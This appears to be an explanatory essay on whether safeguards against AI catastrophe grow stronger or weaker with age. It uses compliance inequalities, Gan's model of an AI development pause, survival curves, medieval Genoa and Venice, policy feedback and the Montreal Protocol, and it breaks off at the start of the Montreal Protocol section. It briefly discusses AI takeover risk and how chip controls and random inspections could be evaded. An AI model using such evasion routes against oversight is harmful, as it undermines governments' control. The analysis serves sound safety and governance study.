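# Self-reinforcing and self-eroding safeguards against AI catastrophe

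## What does it mean for a safeguard to reinforce or erode itself?

A safeguard against AI catastrophe is any condition, rule, device or institution that blocks one or more routes to catastrophe while it lasts. Catastrophe here means anything from the deaths of millions of people to human extinction, and it includes futures in which people survive but can no longer control their own affairs. Possible safeguards include functions inside AI chips that report the chip's location, treaties that cap the computing power a developer may use, government institutes that test new models, and even a scientific dead end that nobody planned. Whether a safeguard would last is a separate question from whether it would work, and it depends partly on how the safeguard's operation changes the incentives of those who have to keep it in place.

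### Many routes, one safeguard

AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways. People might misuse it, for example to develop a new biological weapon. An AI system that has escaped its makers' control might pursue goals incompatible with human survival. AI might also weaken strategic deterrence, the threat of retaliation that restrains nuclear powers, and so tempt a government to strike first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists all three risks in arguing for a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, covers much of the same material under the headings of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*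 calls such risks disjunctive, meaning that any one of them is enough to cause disaster.

If three independent routes to AI catastrophe each carried a 10% risk over some period, the combined risk would be about 27%. A safeguard that completely closed one route would still leave a 19% risk, while one that closed all three would leave none for as long as it held. Engineers use the term "common-mode failure" for a single fault that disables several protections at once. By analogy, a single safeguard that would block every route to AI catastrophe is a "common-mode defeater", or shared safeguard.

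Pure cases are rare. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) classifies the ways humanity might survive AI. One is a technical plateau, in which scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. The paper defines the plateau strongly enough to rule out destruction by terrorist misuse as well as by rogue AI, so it is a pure case by definition. A deliberate halt comes close. Scher and colleagues want one mainly because they fear an AI takeover, but they expect it to reduce misuse and geopolitical instability too. However, their draft leaves today's AI in use, and IISD notes that misuse is harder to prevent with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A halt would therefore limit misuse but not prevent it entirely.

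A shared safeguard is valuable because it is broad, but that breadth also makes its lapse unusually bad. In the example above, the risk jumps from zero to 27% on the day the safeguard ends. It might jump higher if chips and algorithms have improved in the meantime and nobody has kept up the narrower precautions. Researchers disagree about how long the safeguard must last. Scher and colleagues want a halt to hold until researchers can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Cappelen and colleagues consider a ban lasting thousands of years, and conclude that it "needs to be an equilibrium", meaning that no party has reason to leave it.

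### Four terms

A safeguard is self-enforcing when each party, given what the others do, is better off complying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause on AI development between two rival powers as such a safeguard. Each power would do best by advancing in secret while the other waits. But if the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and both end up in an open race that is worse for each of them than the pause. With the payoffs Gan chooses, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make complying the better choice. This holds only if each power expects the other to comply. A power that expects its rival to cheat does best to cheat as well, so racing is also an equilibrium of the game.

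Self-enforcement describes a safeguard at one moment, while self-reinforcement and self-erosion describe how it changes over time. A safeguard is self-reinforcing when its operation widens the range of conditions under which parties will keep it, and self-eroding when its operation narrows that range. The distinction comes from *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004), which uses the term "self-undermining" instead of "self-eroding."

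Gan's model contains an example of reinforcement and one of erosion. If the pause requires both countries to carry out the same safety research, and inspectors check that they do, the research makes staying in the pause less dangerous. Cooperation is then worth more, and a secret advance is less tempting. In Gan's example, the last month in which both countries would still keep the agreement moves from 18.9 to 25.5. The reinforcement is modest because Gan models the safety gain as a single step rather than a process that builds month by month.

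A leading country that slows down alone is an example of self-erosion, because its restraint uses up the lead that makes restraint possible. Its rival continues its own research and keeps absorbing what the leader has already discovered, so each month of restraint narrows the gap and shortens the time the leader can keep holding back. In Gan's calibration, if the leader stops completely, the rival catches up after 12 months.

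External decay is weakening that the safeguard itself does not cause. When both countries in Gan's model pause, the gap between them stays fixed, but the stock of computing hardware keeps growing, as Gan assumes it would under any policy. A secret programme launched late in the pause therefore has more hardware and catches up sooner. The time available to respond falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. A fixed limit on training also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, but they acknowledge that improvements in algorithms and data make a model trained at any given scale more capable. Their draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms and lets the parties change the limit.

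Whether a safeguard is eroding itself or decaying for external reasons depends on the causes, which can be hard to identify. If a pause led companies to stockpile idle chips for use after it ended, the pause would be partly responsible for the hardware growth that Gan treats as external. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Parties can often counter external decay by updating the safeguard, for example by lowering a limit or adding inspectors. If a safeguard erodes itself, applying more of it may speed up the erosion, so the design has to change. A self-reinforcing safeguard can still run out. Even with the safety research included, Gan's agreement ends at month 25.5 because the hardware keeps growing.

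### Strong, costly to remove, or growing harder to remove

A safeguard can be strong today, hard to remove, or becoming harder to remove, and these three properties are easy to confuse. Chip controls illustrate the difference well. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or attached to an AI chip that reports on or limits the chip's use, or proves facts about it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an ambitious version, in which a separate "guarantee processor" governs the AI chip and a secure enclosure protects both against tampering.

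A mechanism's strength today depends on what it would stop if someone tried to break the rules this year. By that measure, the field is at an early stage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a rudimentary prototype that estimates the location of Nvidia H100 chips from communication delays. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that mechanisms on the chip itself are rated low in technological readiness and have no functional prototypes.

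Now suppose that engineers overcome all this, and that stripping the control out of a chip costs its owner $5,000. Owners will leave it in place as long as an unrestricted chip is worth less than $5,000 extra to them. That barrier may hold for years, but it doesn't grow. Removing the control will still cost $5,000 in the fifth year, or less if attackers have learned from practice. Such a control is sticky but not yet self-reinforcing. Aarne and Petrie plan for a system that needs continuous defence, with supervised factories, a register of chips, random testing of finished devices, and a watch for stockpiles of powerful chips that never had the control.

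A control involves positive feedback only if its own operation makes it harder to remove over time. For example, customers and regulators might come to rely on the reports from controlled chips, so that each additional controlled chip in service makes an altered one harder to sell or use. Removing the control might then cost an owner $5,000 in the first year and $20,000 in the fifth, even though the enclosure hasn't changed.

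In other settings too, a safeguard's current strength doesn't determine how well it will last. A government could impose a strict moratorium by decree and revoke it in an afternoon. A forum in which companies only report their safety tests might prevent very little now, yet become harder to leave every year as its membership grows.

### The compliance condition

A simple inequality makes the definitions usable. Let G be what a party gains by cheating, p the chance that others catch it, and L what it loses when they do. A cheat can expect G minus p × L, so a party that weighs only these things complies while

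p × L > G.

Suppose p = 0.5 and L = 10, so the party complies while G is below 5. If G is 4, the margin is 1. After some years of inspections, the inspectors know better where to look, and p rises to 0.8. The agreement now survives any G below 8, and the margin has grown to 4. This is self-reinforcement, because running the agreement improved detection. But G may also have changed over those years. If everyone else has stopped, a lone cheater would have no competition, which could raise G to 9. The agreement would then fail despite the better detection, because 0.8 × 10 is less than 9.

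The same reasoning applies to ordinary regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a firm that saves 100 million rupees a year by neglecting data protection but stands to lose 3.5 billion in penalties and reputational damage. If there is a 15% chance that a breach occurs and the regulator catches it, neglect has an expected cost of 525 million rupees, so the firm complies. It would keep complying until that chance fell to about 3%. Since the fines are already large, the weak point is the chance of being caught, and a regulator without staff gets poor compliance even if the law is well drafted.

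In practice p usually depends on the size of the violation, so a safeguard can meet the compliance condition for large violations but fail it for small ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors test perhaps one finished chip in a thousand. At that rate, someone who slips a thousand doctored chips into the supply has a 63% chance of having at least one tested. With a hundred doctored chips, the chance is under 10%. Stealing a powerful model out of the controlled system might take only one compromised device, which random sampling would almost certainly miss.

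Gan's 32% comes from the same inequality. A successful secret advance is worth 3.2 to the country that makes it, the pause is worth 2.5, and an open race is worth 1.0. So G is 0.7, the gain from 2.5 to 3.2, and L is 2.2, the drop from 3.2 to 1.0 if the advance is detected. Dividing G by L gives 0.32. Matched safety research raises the value of the pause to about 2.6, which cuts G to 0.6 and the required chance of detection to 27%. External decay lowers p, the chance of timely detection. If monitoring stays at its original intensity, the shorter response window at month 24 reduces p to about 17%, far below the required level.

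The countries could pay for more monitoring, but a safeguard holds only if each party prefers it to having no safeguard, as well as to cheating on it. At month 24, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs so much that the pause is worth only 0.7 to each country, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing, so both would rather have no agreement. All these values are illustrative, and Gan says that some have no evidence behind them, so the directions of change are more reliable than the dates.

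L can also change, because a penalty counts only if someone would really impose it. In a more pessimistic version of Gan's model, an immediate race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A country that caught its rival cheating would then rather keep waiting than restart the race, and because the rival knows this, no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes credible. The pause has then created the penalty that protects it, although hardware growth ends the arrangement at month 10.4.

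Whether a safeguard reinforces or erodes itself therefore depends on how its own operation changes p, L and G for each party. If the effects favour compliance for every party whose departure would end the safeguard, its failure rate should fall with age, other things equal. The failure rate is the chance per year that a safeguard that has lasted so far now fails. The effects can differ between parties. In Gan's main example, the two countries would share control equally after an open race. If the leader would get 55% instead, the agreement becomes more attractive to the leader and less attractive to the follower, whose temptation to cheat grows. The last month in which both would keep the agreement falls from 18.9 to 10.8.

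## How much does feedback change how long a safeguard lasts?

Feedback changes how long a safeguard lasts by changing its yearly failure rate. Write h(t) for the rate at age t. The chance S(t) that the safeguard is still in place at that age depends on the total of the rates it has passed through:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

If a safeguard's failure rate stays at 5% a year, the total over twenty years is 20 × 0.05 = 1, and the chance that the safeguard lasts that long is e⁻¹, or about 37%. The total isn't a probability and can be well above 1. The chance of survival falls exponentially with the total because each year's failures come only from the safeguards still standing.

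Three safeguards all start with a rate of 5% a year. One has no feedback, so its rate stays constant. A self-reinforcing one has a rate of 0.05e^(−0.1t) after t years, which falls by roughly a tenth each year. A self-eroding one has a rate of 0.05e^(0.1t), which rises by roughly a tenth each year.

| Failure rate | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
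| Constant | 61% | 37% | 8% | 0 |
| Falling | 73% | 65% | 61% | 61% |
| Rising | 42% | 4% | almost 0 | 0 |

An observer could hardly tell the three safeguards apart in the first year, when their chances of failing are 4.9%, 4.6% and 5.1%. By year 20, the falling failure rate is 0.7% and the rising one is 37%.

Much of the danger for the self-reinforcing safeguard comes early. It has a 39% chance of ever failing, and 27 of those 39 percentage points come from its first ten years. For a government to have a 90% chance of its safeguard lasting 50 years, starting from the same 5% failure rate, the rate would need to fall by about 38% a year. Few feedbacks are likely to work that fast, so a self-reinforcing safeguard would still need a low failure rate at launch or some other protection while the feedback builds up.

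### Why a falling rate may not fall fast enough

The safeguard with the falling failure rate has about a 61% chance of lasting indefinitely, because its accumulated rate never exceeds 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, and e^(−0.5) is about 0.61. That limit equals ten years of risk at the starting rate. Medical statisticians use the same curve for patients who may never relapse. *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula* (2020) gives the share who never relapse as exp(−α/β), where α is the starting rate and β is the speed of its decline. Because only the ratio matters, halving the starting rate or doubling the speed of decline would each raise the 61% to 78%.

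A safeguard has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if its failure rate, added up over all future time, is finite. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this condition to the cumulative risk facing civilisation as a whole.

A rate can fall forever and still fail this condition. Suppose it follows 0.05/(1 + t/10), which starts at 5% and at first declines just as fast as the self-reinforcing example. After a century the rate is below half a percent, but its total over time keeps growing slowly, without limit. The chance of survival therefore falls towards zero, from 58% at 20 years to 30% at 100 years and 10% at 1,000 years. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which ten secure years make it possible to secure another twenty, and those twenty another forty. The chance of survival there also falls towards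 zero if every stage carries an equal risk of failure.

A minimum failure rate above zero has a larger effect. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) describes someone who protects data by adding one hard drive a year and replacing any that fail. If each drive has an even chance of surviving a year and the drives fail independently, the data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever. But any constant yearly chance of losing all the drives at once, however small, reduces that to zero. Suppose the self-reinforcing safeguard also faces a 0.5% yearly chance of ending through a war or a coup, and that successful operation doesn't lower this risk. Its chance of lasting 20 years falls from 65% to 59%, but its chance of lasting 500 years falls from 61% to 5%.

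How much a small, permanent risk of failure matters depends on how long the safeguard has to last. If researchers need 30 years to make superintelligence safe, a small risk each year is tolerable, even though the safeguard would almost certainly fail eventually. The same yearly risk is a serious problem for a ban meant to hold for thousands of years.

A lasting safeguard also doesn't guarantee lasting survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if technology stopped permanently at a level with some yearly risk of catastrophe, the risk would accumulate until catastrophe became certain. Their argument concerns a standstill in all technology, so it applies less directly to a halt on advanced AI that lets medicine and other defences improve. But it still counts against aiming for permanence without considering which dangers the safeguard leaves open.

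### A threshold at launch

The three curves take the direction of the feedback as given. In practice the same design might grow in one setting and wither in another, depending on how much support it has at the start. A simple model of this lets x stand for the safeguard's strength, from 0 (defunct) to 1 (fully entrenched), and supposes that

dx/dt = r·x(x − a)(1 − x).

Here r sets the speed of change and a is a threshold between 0 and 1. The safeguard grows towards 1 when x is above a, because every factor is positive, and shrinks towards 0 when x is below a, because the factor (x − a) is negative.

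With a = 0.4 and r = 1 per year, a safeguard launched at a strength of 0.45 reaches 0.9 in about 11 years, while an otherwise identical one launched at 0.35 falls to 0.1 in about 10. Neither strength changes by much more than 0.05 in the first three years, so it would be hard to predict this difference from early results.

Now suppose the failure rate also depends on the safeguard's strength, x, and equals (1 − x)/11 a year. A safeguard launched at 0.45 starts with a failure rate of 5% and has a 68% chance of lasting 20 years. One launched at 0.35 starts at 5.9% and has a 21% chance. The stronger safeguard also meets the finite-total condition, because as x nears 1, the remaining gap, 1 − x, shrinks by a steady proportion each year. The weaker safeguard has no chance of lasting indefinitely, while the stronger one's chance is about 68%, which would rise to 87% with a launch at 0.6.

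What would set a in practice? Crokidakis (2026), in *The propensity for disobedience*, derives an equation of this form from people's reasons for obeying rules such as traffic laws. Rewritten for the share of people who comply, the threshold is

a = (B + C − pF)/(s + R).

B is the benefit of breaking the rule, C is the cost of complying, p is the chance of punishment, and F is the fine. The term s is the social penalty for breaking a rule that everyone else keeps, and R is the good reputation that comes from keeping it. These last two terms measure how strongly other people's compliance affects each person's choice.

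The numerator has the same form as the compliance condition, with B + C corresponding to G, the gain from cheating, and pF to p × L, the expected loss. If p × L exceeds G, the threshold is below zero and compliance spreads from any starting point. If G exceeds p × L by more than s + R, the threshold is above 1 and compliance collapses even if nearly everyone begins by complying. The starting point matters only between these extremes. With the values Crokidakis uses (B = 1, C = 0.2, F = 5, s = 0.3, R = 0.6), it matters when the chance of punishment is between 6% and 24%, and at 15% the threshold is one half.

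For an AI safeguard, the equivalent of s + R would be anything that makes compliance more valuable as others join. Cloud companies might refuse to house chips that lack a working control, or insurers might charge more for models that no recognised institute had tested. Such effects lower the threshold only if they matter enough to the party tempted to leave. A state that builds its own chips and data centres may care little about either.

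Wider compliance can also raise each remaining violator's chance of being caught. Suppose inspectors can investigate ten suspicious sites a year. If there are ten such sites, they can visit them all, but if there are a hundred, each has only a one-in-ten chance of a visit.

Because of the threshold, a temporary effort can have a permanent effect. Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) argues that a temporary rise in enforcement capacity can permanently lower crime if it tips the system into a state where few people offend. With Crokidakis's numbers, if 40% of people comply and the chance of punishment is 15%, compliance collapses because it is below the 50% threshold. Raising the chance of punishment to 20% lowers the threshold to 22%, so compliance starts to grow. Once compliance passes 50%, the chance of punishment can return to 15% and compliance will keep growing.

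The model describes a large population, in which one person's choice hardly changes the total, but an agreement on advanced AI might depend on two or three states. If one of them left, x would drop at once, perhaps to below the threshold. The model also assumes that a doesn't change. If the chance of timely detection falls every year, as in Gan's model of a pause, the threshold gradually rises, and a safeguard that began above it can end up below it.

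The feedback might also run the other way. If a lone cheater gains more when everyone else has stopped, each additional complier makes cheating more tempting. Crokidakis models a version of this in which rule-breaking becomes less attractive as it spreads. The model then has no tipping point, and the population can settle at a stable mixture of compliance and violation. Such a mixture is tolerable for traffic law, but not for a ban on superintelligence if a single violator is enough to cause the catastrophe.

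Chance also affects how long a safeguard lasts. Ecologists use threshold equations for animals that need company to find mates or avoid predators, and whose numbers dwindle once they fall below a critical size. In a simulation in *Analysis and control of pre-extinction dynamics in stochastic populations* (2014), a population far above its threshold persists for a very long time before random fluctuations drive it to extinction. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010) reviews how long extinction tends to take. If the only randomness is in individual births and deaths, the expected time to extinction grows exponentially with the population size the habitat can support. If the environment varies strongly, so that a bad year hurts every animal at once, that time may grow much more slowly with population size. By analogy, recruiting more members should protect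 a safeguard well against scattered defections, but less well against a war or a technical breakthrough that changes every member's incentives together.

### Why old institutions are weak evidence

A group of institutions can show a falling failure rate even if none of them has changed. So the fact that an institution has lasted for centuries does not by itself show that it grew stronger through self-reinforcement.

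Suppose founders set up 1,000 institutions. Half are fragile, with a constant failure rate of 10% a year, and half are sturdy, with a constant rate of 1%. The average rate at the start is 5.5%. After 20 years, about 68 of the fragile ones and 409 of the sturdy ones remain, and the average rate among these survivors is 2.3%. The average fell because most of the fragile ones failed, not because any institution became safer.

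*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collects many examples of this selection effect. The reoffending rate among released prisoners falls the longer they stay out of prison. This could be because they gradually reform, but the rate would also fall if some had reformed before release and the rest never would, with each person's risk staying constant. The effect can also hide increasing risk. If some marriages become steadily more likely to end in divorce and others never will, the overall divorce rate rises at first and then falls.

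Uncertainty about a single institution produces a similar pattern. The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. For example, a book that has been in print for 300 years seems likely to outlast one in print for three. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that this doesn't require the book to have become more robust. If its failure rate is constant but unknown, each further year in print is evidence against the higher rates. Under a rule that Ord takes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that has survived n yearly trials has a 1/(n + 2) chance of failing in the next. The estimate falls from 4.5% after 20 years to 1.9% after 50.

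Ord also shows that expected future life can grow with age even when the true failure rate is rising, provided that the size of the rate is uncertain and could be close to zero. This holds when the rate rises as a power of age, such as its square, but not when it rises exponentially, as it does for the self-eroding safeguard in the table.

The cause of an old institution's low failure rate may not matter much to someone deciding whether to rely on it, but it matters a great deal to someone designing a new safeguard. A new institution drawn from the same mixture starts with a failure rate of 5.5%, not the survivors' 2.3%, and waiting will not improve the institution. Selection also needs many attempts, some of which fail, and a shared safeguard against AI catastrophe may get only one attempt.

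A failure rate that rises with age can also be misleading. Vaupel and Yashin consider a machine that runs as long as either of its two independent components works. If the components have constant failure rates of 10% and 5% a year, the machine's failure rate starts at zero and climbs to about 5.5% after 30 years. It rises because a machine still running by then has probably lost its backup, even though neither component deteriorates with age. An agreement with two separate verification systems could show the same rise without eroding itself.

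### What evidence would tell them apart

More precise failure curves would not be enough. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) discusses an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a standard survival curve to data on how often AI systems complete tasks of different lengths. The curve has a parameter k that is below 1 when the failure rate falls with time, and Hamilton's estimates clustered around 0.6. These estimates establish a decline, but k alone can't show whether an agent becomes more reliable as it works or whether the runs that get far were easier from the start. With a k of 0.6, the failure rate added up over time also grows without limit, so an institution with that curve would have no chance of lasting indefinitely.

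Better evidence comes from following individual institutions. Ord suggests inspecting each object closely or testing the same one repeatedly. For a safeguard, that could mean measuring the parts of the compliance condition over time. Inspectors could plant mock violations every few years and record how many their colleagues find. Researchers could also estimate what a member would lose by leaving in the fifth year and in the fifteenth. If detection improves or members would lose more by leaving, and the safeguard's own operation explains the change, the institution really has strengthened.

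Researchers could also sort institutions by traits they had at their founding, such as secure funding or legal independence. In the example of the 1,000 institutions, separating the fragile from the sturdy would show a constant failure rate in each group and no strengthening. If the rate still fell within each group, that would be better evidence of reinforcement, though unrecorded differences between institutions could produce the same decline.

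Even a randomised experiment can mislead researchers about feedback. Suppose a design feature protects half of the institutions that receive it and does nothing for the others. The unprotected ones fail sooner, so the protected ones make up a growing share of the surviving institutions with the feature. As Vaupel and Yashin warn, a researcher comparing failure rates with and without the feature would see its benefit grow over time and might mistake this for self-reinforcement.

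The survival of one young safeguard is only weak evidence that its failure rate is falling. If an observer considers the constant, falling and rising curves in the table equally likely, ten years of survival raises the probability of a falling rate only from 33% to 41%. The observer would learn more if the same safeguard faced similar shocks at different ages, such as two changes of government or two disputes over inspections. Some historical institutions have faced such repeated tests, and their records show what changed in between.

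## Why do some institutions grow stronger with age while others undermine themselves?

Institutions grow stronger or weaker with age partly because they slowly change the conditions that led people to comply. Greif and Laitin call these conditions quasi-parameters. In a model of an agreement, a parameter is something the analyst holds fixed, such as the parties' wealth, and a variable is something the model explains, such as whether they comply. A quasi-parameter can be treated as fixed over a year or two, because nobody changes their behaviour in response to small movements in it, but the institution itself changes it over decades.

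All three terms of the compliance condition, p × L > G, can be quasi-parameters. For example, a peace that makes a city rich raises G, the gain from cheating, if a cheat could seize the wealth.

### Erosion that nobody notices

Small changes in these quantities usually don't affect behaviour, and Greif and Laitin give three reasons. People seldom know all the facts that make a rule worth following, so they go by whether others still follow it. They also have limited attention, so they follow a familiar rule rather than work out the best choice each time. Finally, someone who sees that conditions have changed can't easily get everyone else to switch at once, so the old rule remains the best guess about what others will do.

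Suppose the expected loss from cheating stays at 5, while the gain starts at 2 and rises by 0.2 a year because of how the institution works. Everyone complies for 15 years, after which the gain exceeds the expected loss. The compliance record would show no problem until then, although the institution would have become fragile much earlier. A shock that briefly added 2 to the gain from cheating would do no harm in year 3, when the gain would reach 4.6. In year 10 the gain would reach 6 and the agreement would fail, and observers would probably blame the shock rather than the gradual rise that preceded it.

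Greif and Laitin therefore expect institutional change to look abrupt even when its causes are gradual. They also conclude that an institution will eventually fail, even without a shock, if it constantly narrows the conditions under which people will keep it.

When people don't know that an arrangement is eroding, their ignorance can also prolong it. If both sides knew when it would collapse, each would have a reason to cheat just before then, then a reason to cheat just before the other did, and so on back towards the present. Greif and Laitin note that far fewer kinds of cooperation can last when the participants know when they will end.

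An institution can reinforce itself without doing its members more good. Greif and Laitin point to state pensions, which help people live longer and may lead them to have fewer children, since they no longer need children to support them in old age. Each worker then supports more pensioners and gets a worse deal. But pensioners become a larger share of the electorate, so political support for the system grows.

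Harmful arrangements can also reinforce themselves. In Nigeria, the federal government shared oil revenue among the states, and an ethnic group that established a separate identity could hope for its own state. The country had 12 states after its civil war and 36 by 1996, almost all dominated by a single group. Greif and Laitin argue that the oil money kept ethnic divisions at the centre of politics.

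### Genoa and Venice

Greif and Laitin's main historical example compares two medieval Italian republics that looked much alike. Elected consuls representing the leading clans governed Genoa from 1096. Each of the two strongest clans would have seized the city if it could, and held back only because the other was armed. The truce let them trade and expand together, which enriched the city and made it more worth seizing. Each clan feared that the other would attack if it looked weak, so both fortified their quarters, built networks of clients, and taught their members to avenge any insult to the clan.

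For a time an outside threat hid the damage. From 1154 the Holy Roman Emperor, Frederick Barbarossa, tried to regain control of northern Italy, and the clans cooperated more closely while he might attack. They acquired possessions overseas, and Genoa grew richer still. Then in 1164 civil wars in Germany drew the emperor away, and the threat fell back to its level before 1154. Genoa had been peaceful then, but this time it sank into a long civil war, which nearly destroyed the city between 1189 and 1194.

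In 1194 a later emperor, who needed Genoa's navy, pressed the clans to hire an outsider each year, called the podestà, to command the army, judge disputes and run the administration. He brought his own soldiers, and if one clan attacked, he would side with the other. The clans could believe he would because he collected his large salary at the end of his term, and a clan that had conquered the city would have had no reason to pay him. He also had no wish to ruin either clan, since his position depended on the balance between them.

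The arrangement was self-enforcing, and it brought peace and growth for a while. But each clan still had strong reason to prepare for the balance to fail, and used wealth gained during the peace to do so. Families formed *alberghi*, alliances whose members took a common surname, and by the fifteenth century about 30 of these dominated the city. Commoners also made money from overseas trade and became organised through the clans' client networks, until they formed their own faction. Eventually no podestà could contain the rivalries, and the system collapsed.

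Venice's clans had also fought for centuries, in their case over the office of Doge, the city's ruler. In the eleventh century Byzantine naval power declined, which opened up trade and made peace at home more valuable. The Venetians responded by limiting what anyone could gain from winning the office. Councils began to restrict the Doge's authority in 1032, and from 1172 he could not act against his councillors' advice. To choose a new Doge, the Venetians drew a committee of 30 by lot from the Great Council of nobles, then held nine more rounds of lots and nominations. No committee could include two members of one family, and nobody could vote on a relative.

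Venice also had many other offices with short terms, and it divided the profits of power among all the important clans, whatever their military strength. Each clan therefore had something to lose if another seized the city, and a clan that tried could expect all the rest to unite against it. The clans had little to gain from fortresses and private followings, so they invested less in them. As the clans grew weaker, a coup became harder to attempt, so the rules held under a wider range of conditions.

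Genoa's system deterred its clans from using their weapons, while Venice's gave clans less reason to acquire weapons. An agreement to pause AI development could resemble either system. If each side uses the pause to stockpile chips and keep a team ready to race, the agreement may hold for years while the temptation to break it grows.

Two cities are not much evidence. Greif and Laitin suggest that Venice probably began with less inequality between its clans and had a series of able leaders, and they don't explain why the two cities chose different institutions. Some of Venice's stability may therefore date from its founding, and selection creates the same difficulty for old institutions in general. Genoa's own history is better evidence. The city faced a similar level of outside threat twice but stayed peaceful only the first time, so something inside it had changed in between.

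### How a policy changes its own politics

Political scientists study the same process in modern government as "policy feedback", the effect of a policy on the later politics that decide its fate. Paul Pierson made the idea prominent in the 1990s by asking why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher found it so hard to cut the welfare state. He answered that welfare programmes had created large groups of people who had planned their lives around the benefits and would fight to keep them. Greif and Laitin agree with much of this but object that growing benefits don't automatically become political support. A good explanation also has to identify which conditions have changed.

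Ferrara (2022), in *The Development of Political Institutions*, describes two broad ways that institutions reinforce themselves. An institution may give power to a group, which uses it to expand the institution and so gains more power. Or people may come to see the institution as normal and proper, and believe this more strongly the longer it operates. Venice probably had both, since its clans had a stake in the system and its citizens may have come to think of themselves as Venetians first.

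More detailed research divides policy feedback into five channels, each of which can run in either direction.

| Channel | Strengthens a policy when | Weakens a policy when |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | People invest in skills and equipment that suit it, so switching becomes costly | Its returns fall, as when a new urban motorway fills with traffic |
| Sociopolitical | The people who benefit organise to defend it | The people who lose organise to fight it |
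| Informational | It runs quietly, and busy politicians leave it alone | A visible failure makes them look for alternatives |
| Fiscal | It has its own reliable source of money | Its costs outgrow that source |
| State capacity | The agency running it gains skill and allies | The agency lacks the means to do its job and fails publicly |

One policy can have both self-reinforcing and self-eroding effects. After the American Civil War, pensions for Union veterans helped build one of the largest agencies in the federal government. As the pensions grew, so did the main veterans' organisation, which lobbied for more. But politicians also used the pensions to reward their supporters, and the programme's reputation for patronage later weakened support for it and for a general old-age pension.

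The balance can also shift over time. The European Union's support for biofuels at first united farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups. As the effects on land use and food prices became clearer, part of this coalition turned against the policy, and the EU reduced its support but did not end it.

In democracies, policies tend to erode their own support in three ways. First, they may impose unexpected losses on groups that are already organised. American fossil-fuel companies and electric utilities, for example, fought state clean-energy laws harder once they realised what the laws would cost them. Second, because voters feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, politicians may campaign on what a policy takes away. Third, better alternatives may appear, making it easy to replace a policy that people had merely put up with. But a lack of alternatives can save a policy under attack.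 In 2017 Republicans narrowly failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, largely because they couldn't agree on a replacement that would not leave 20 million or more people uninsured.

Policies do not automatically reinforce themselves. Galvin and Thurston, in *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, warn that some policies never take hold and others unravel. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, which surveyed the same Americans repeatedly as the Affordable Care Act took effect, found that party loyalty and distrust of government could offset the support generated by the law's benefits. The law's burdens also shaped opinion.

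This is discouraging for safeguards against AI catastrophe. Their main benefit, a disaster that doesn't happen, is invisible and spread across everyone. Their costs fall on a few rich companies that are well placed to lobby. A safeguard would probably need defenders with something concrete to lose, such as firms that sell testing services, or developers that have already paid to comply and don't want to compete with developers that haven't.

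### Complacency after success

A safeguard that works may persuade people they never needed it. Imagine a government that thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If it's real, the chance of disaster is 5% a year without protection. The government adopts a safeguard that blocks the danger completely, and 20 quiet years follow. Those years are no evidence about whether the danger is real, because they would have been quiet either way. But a government that forgot to allow for the safeguard would calculate that 20 quiet years had only a 36% chance of happening if the danger was real, and would lower its probability that the danger is real from 50% to 26%.

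If a safeguard's success caused it to lose support, that would be self-erosion in a pure form. The evidence that this happens is mostly indirect. Surveys in the United States, Britain and Canada show that when governments spend more on something, the public often responds by wanting less spending on it. That could be complacency or a sensible reaction from people who now have enough. Coalitions that win a reform also tend to drift apart afterwards, as their members shift their efforts to other causes.

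In France, Germany and the Netherlands, by contrast, people became more supportive of smoking bans after the bans took effect. But a smoking ban gives people cleaner air every day, while a safeguard against a rare catastrophe gives them no benefit they would notice.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that visible crises draw money and skilled staff away from prevention until institutions can no longer plan ahead. In Sahoo's simulations of a future in which advanced AI helps allocate public resources, human capacity to govern declines past recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with the usual remedies. These time ranges follow from the model's assumptions and aren't based on field data. The underlying idea is plausible, and it suggests a specific protection, a prevention budget that governments can't divert in an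 emergency.

### How the Montreal Protocol changed its members' incentives

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best example of a treaty that made itself easier to keep. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans and which destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The first version required only a 50% cut by 1998. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete ban and extended the treaty to more chemicals. The OECD lists the procedure for tightening controls among the treaty's main innovations, alongside its funding and compliance arrangements.

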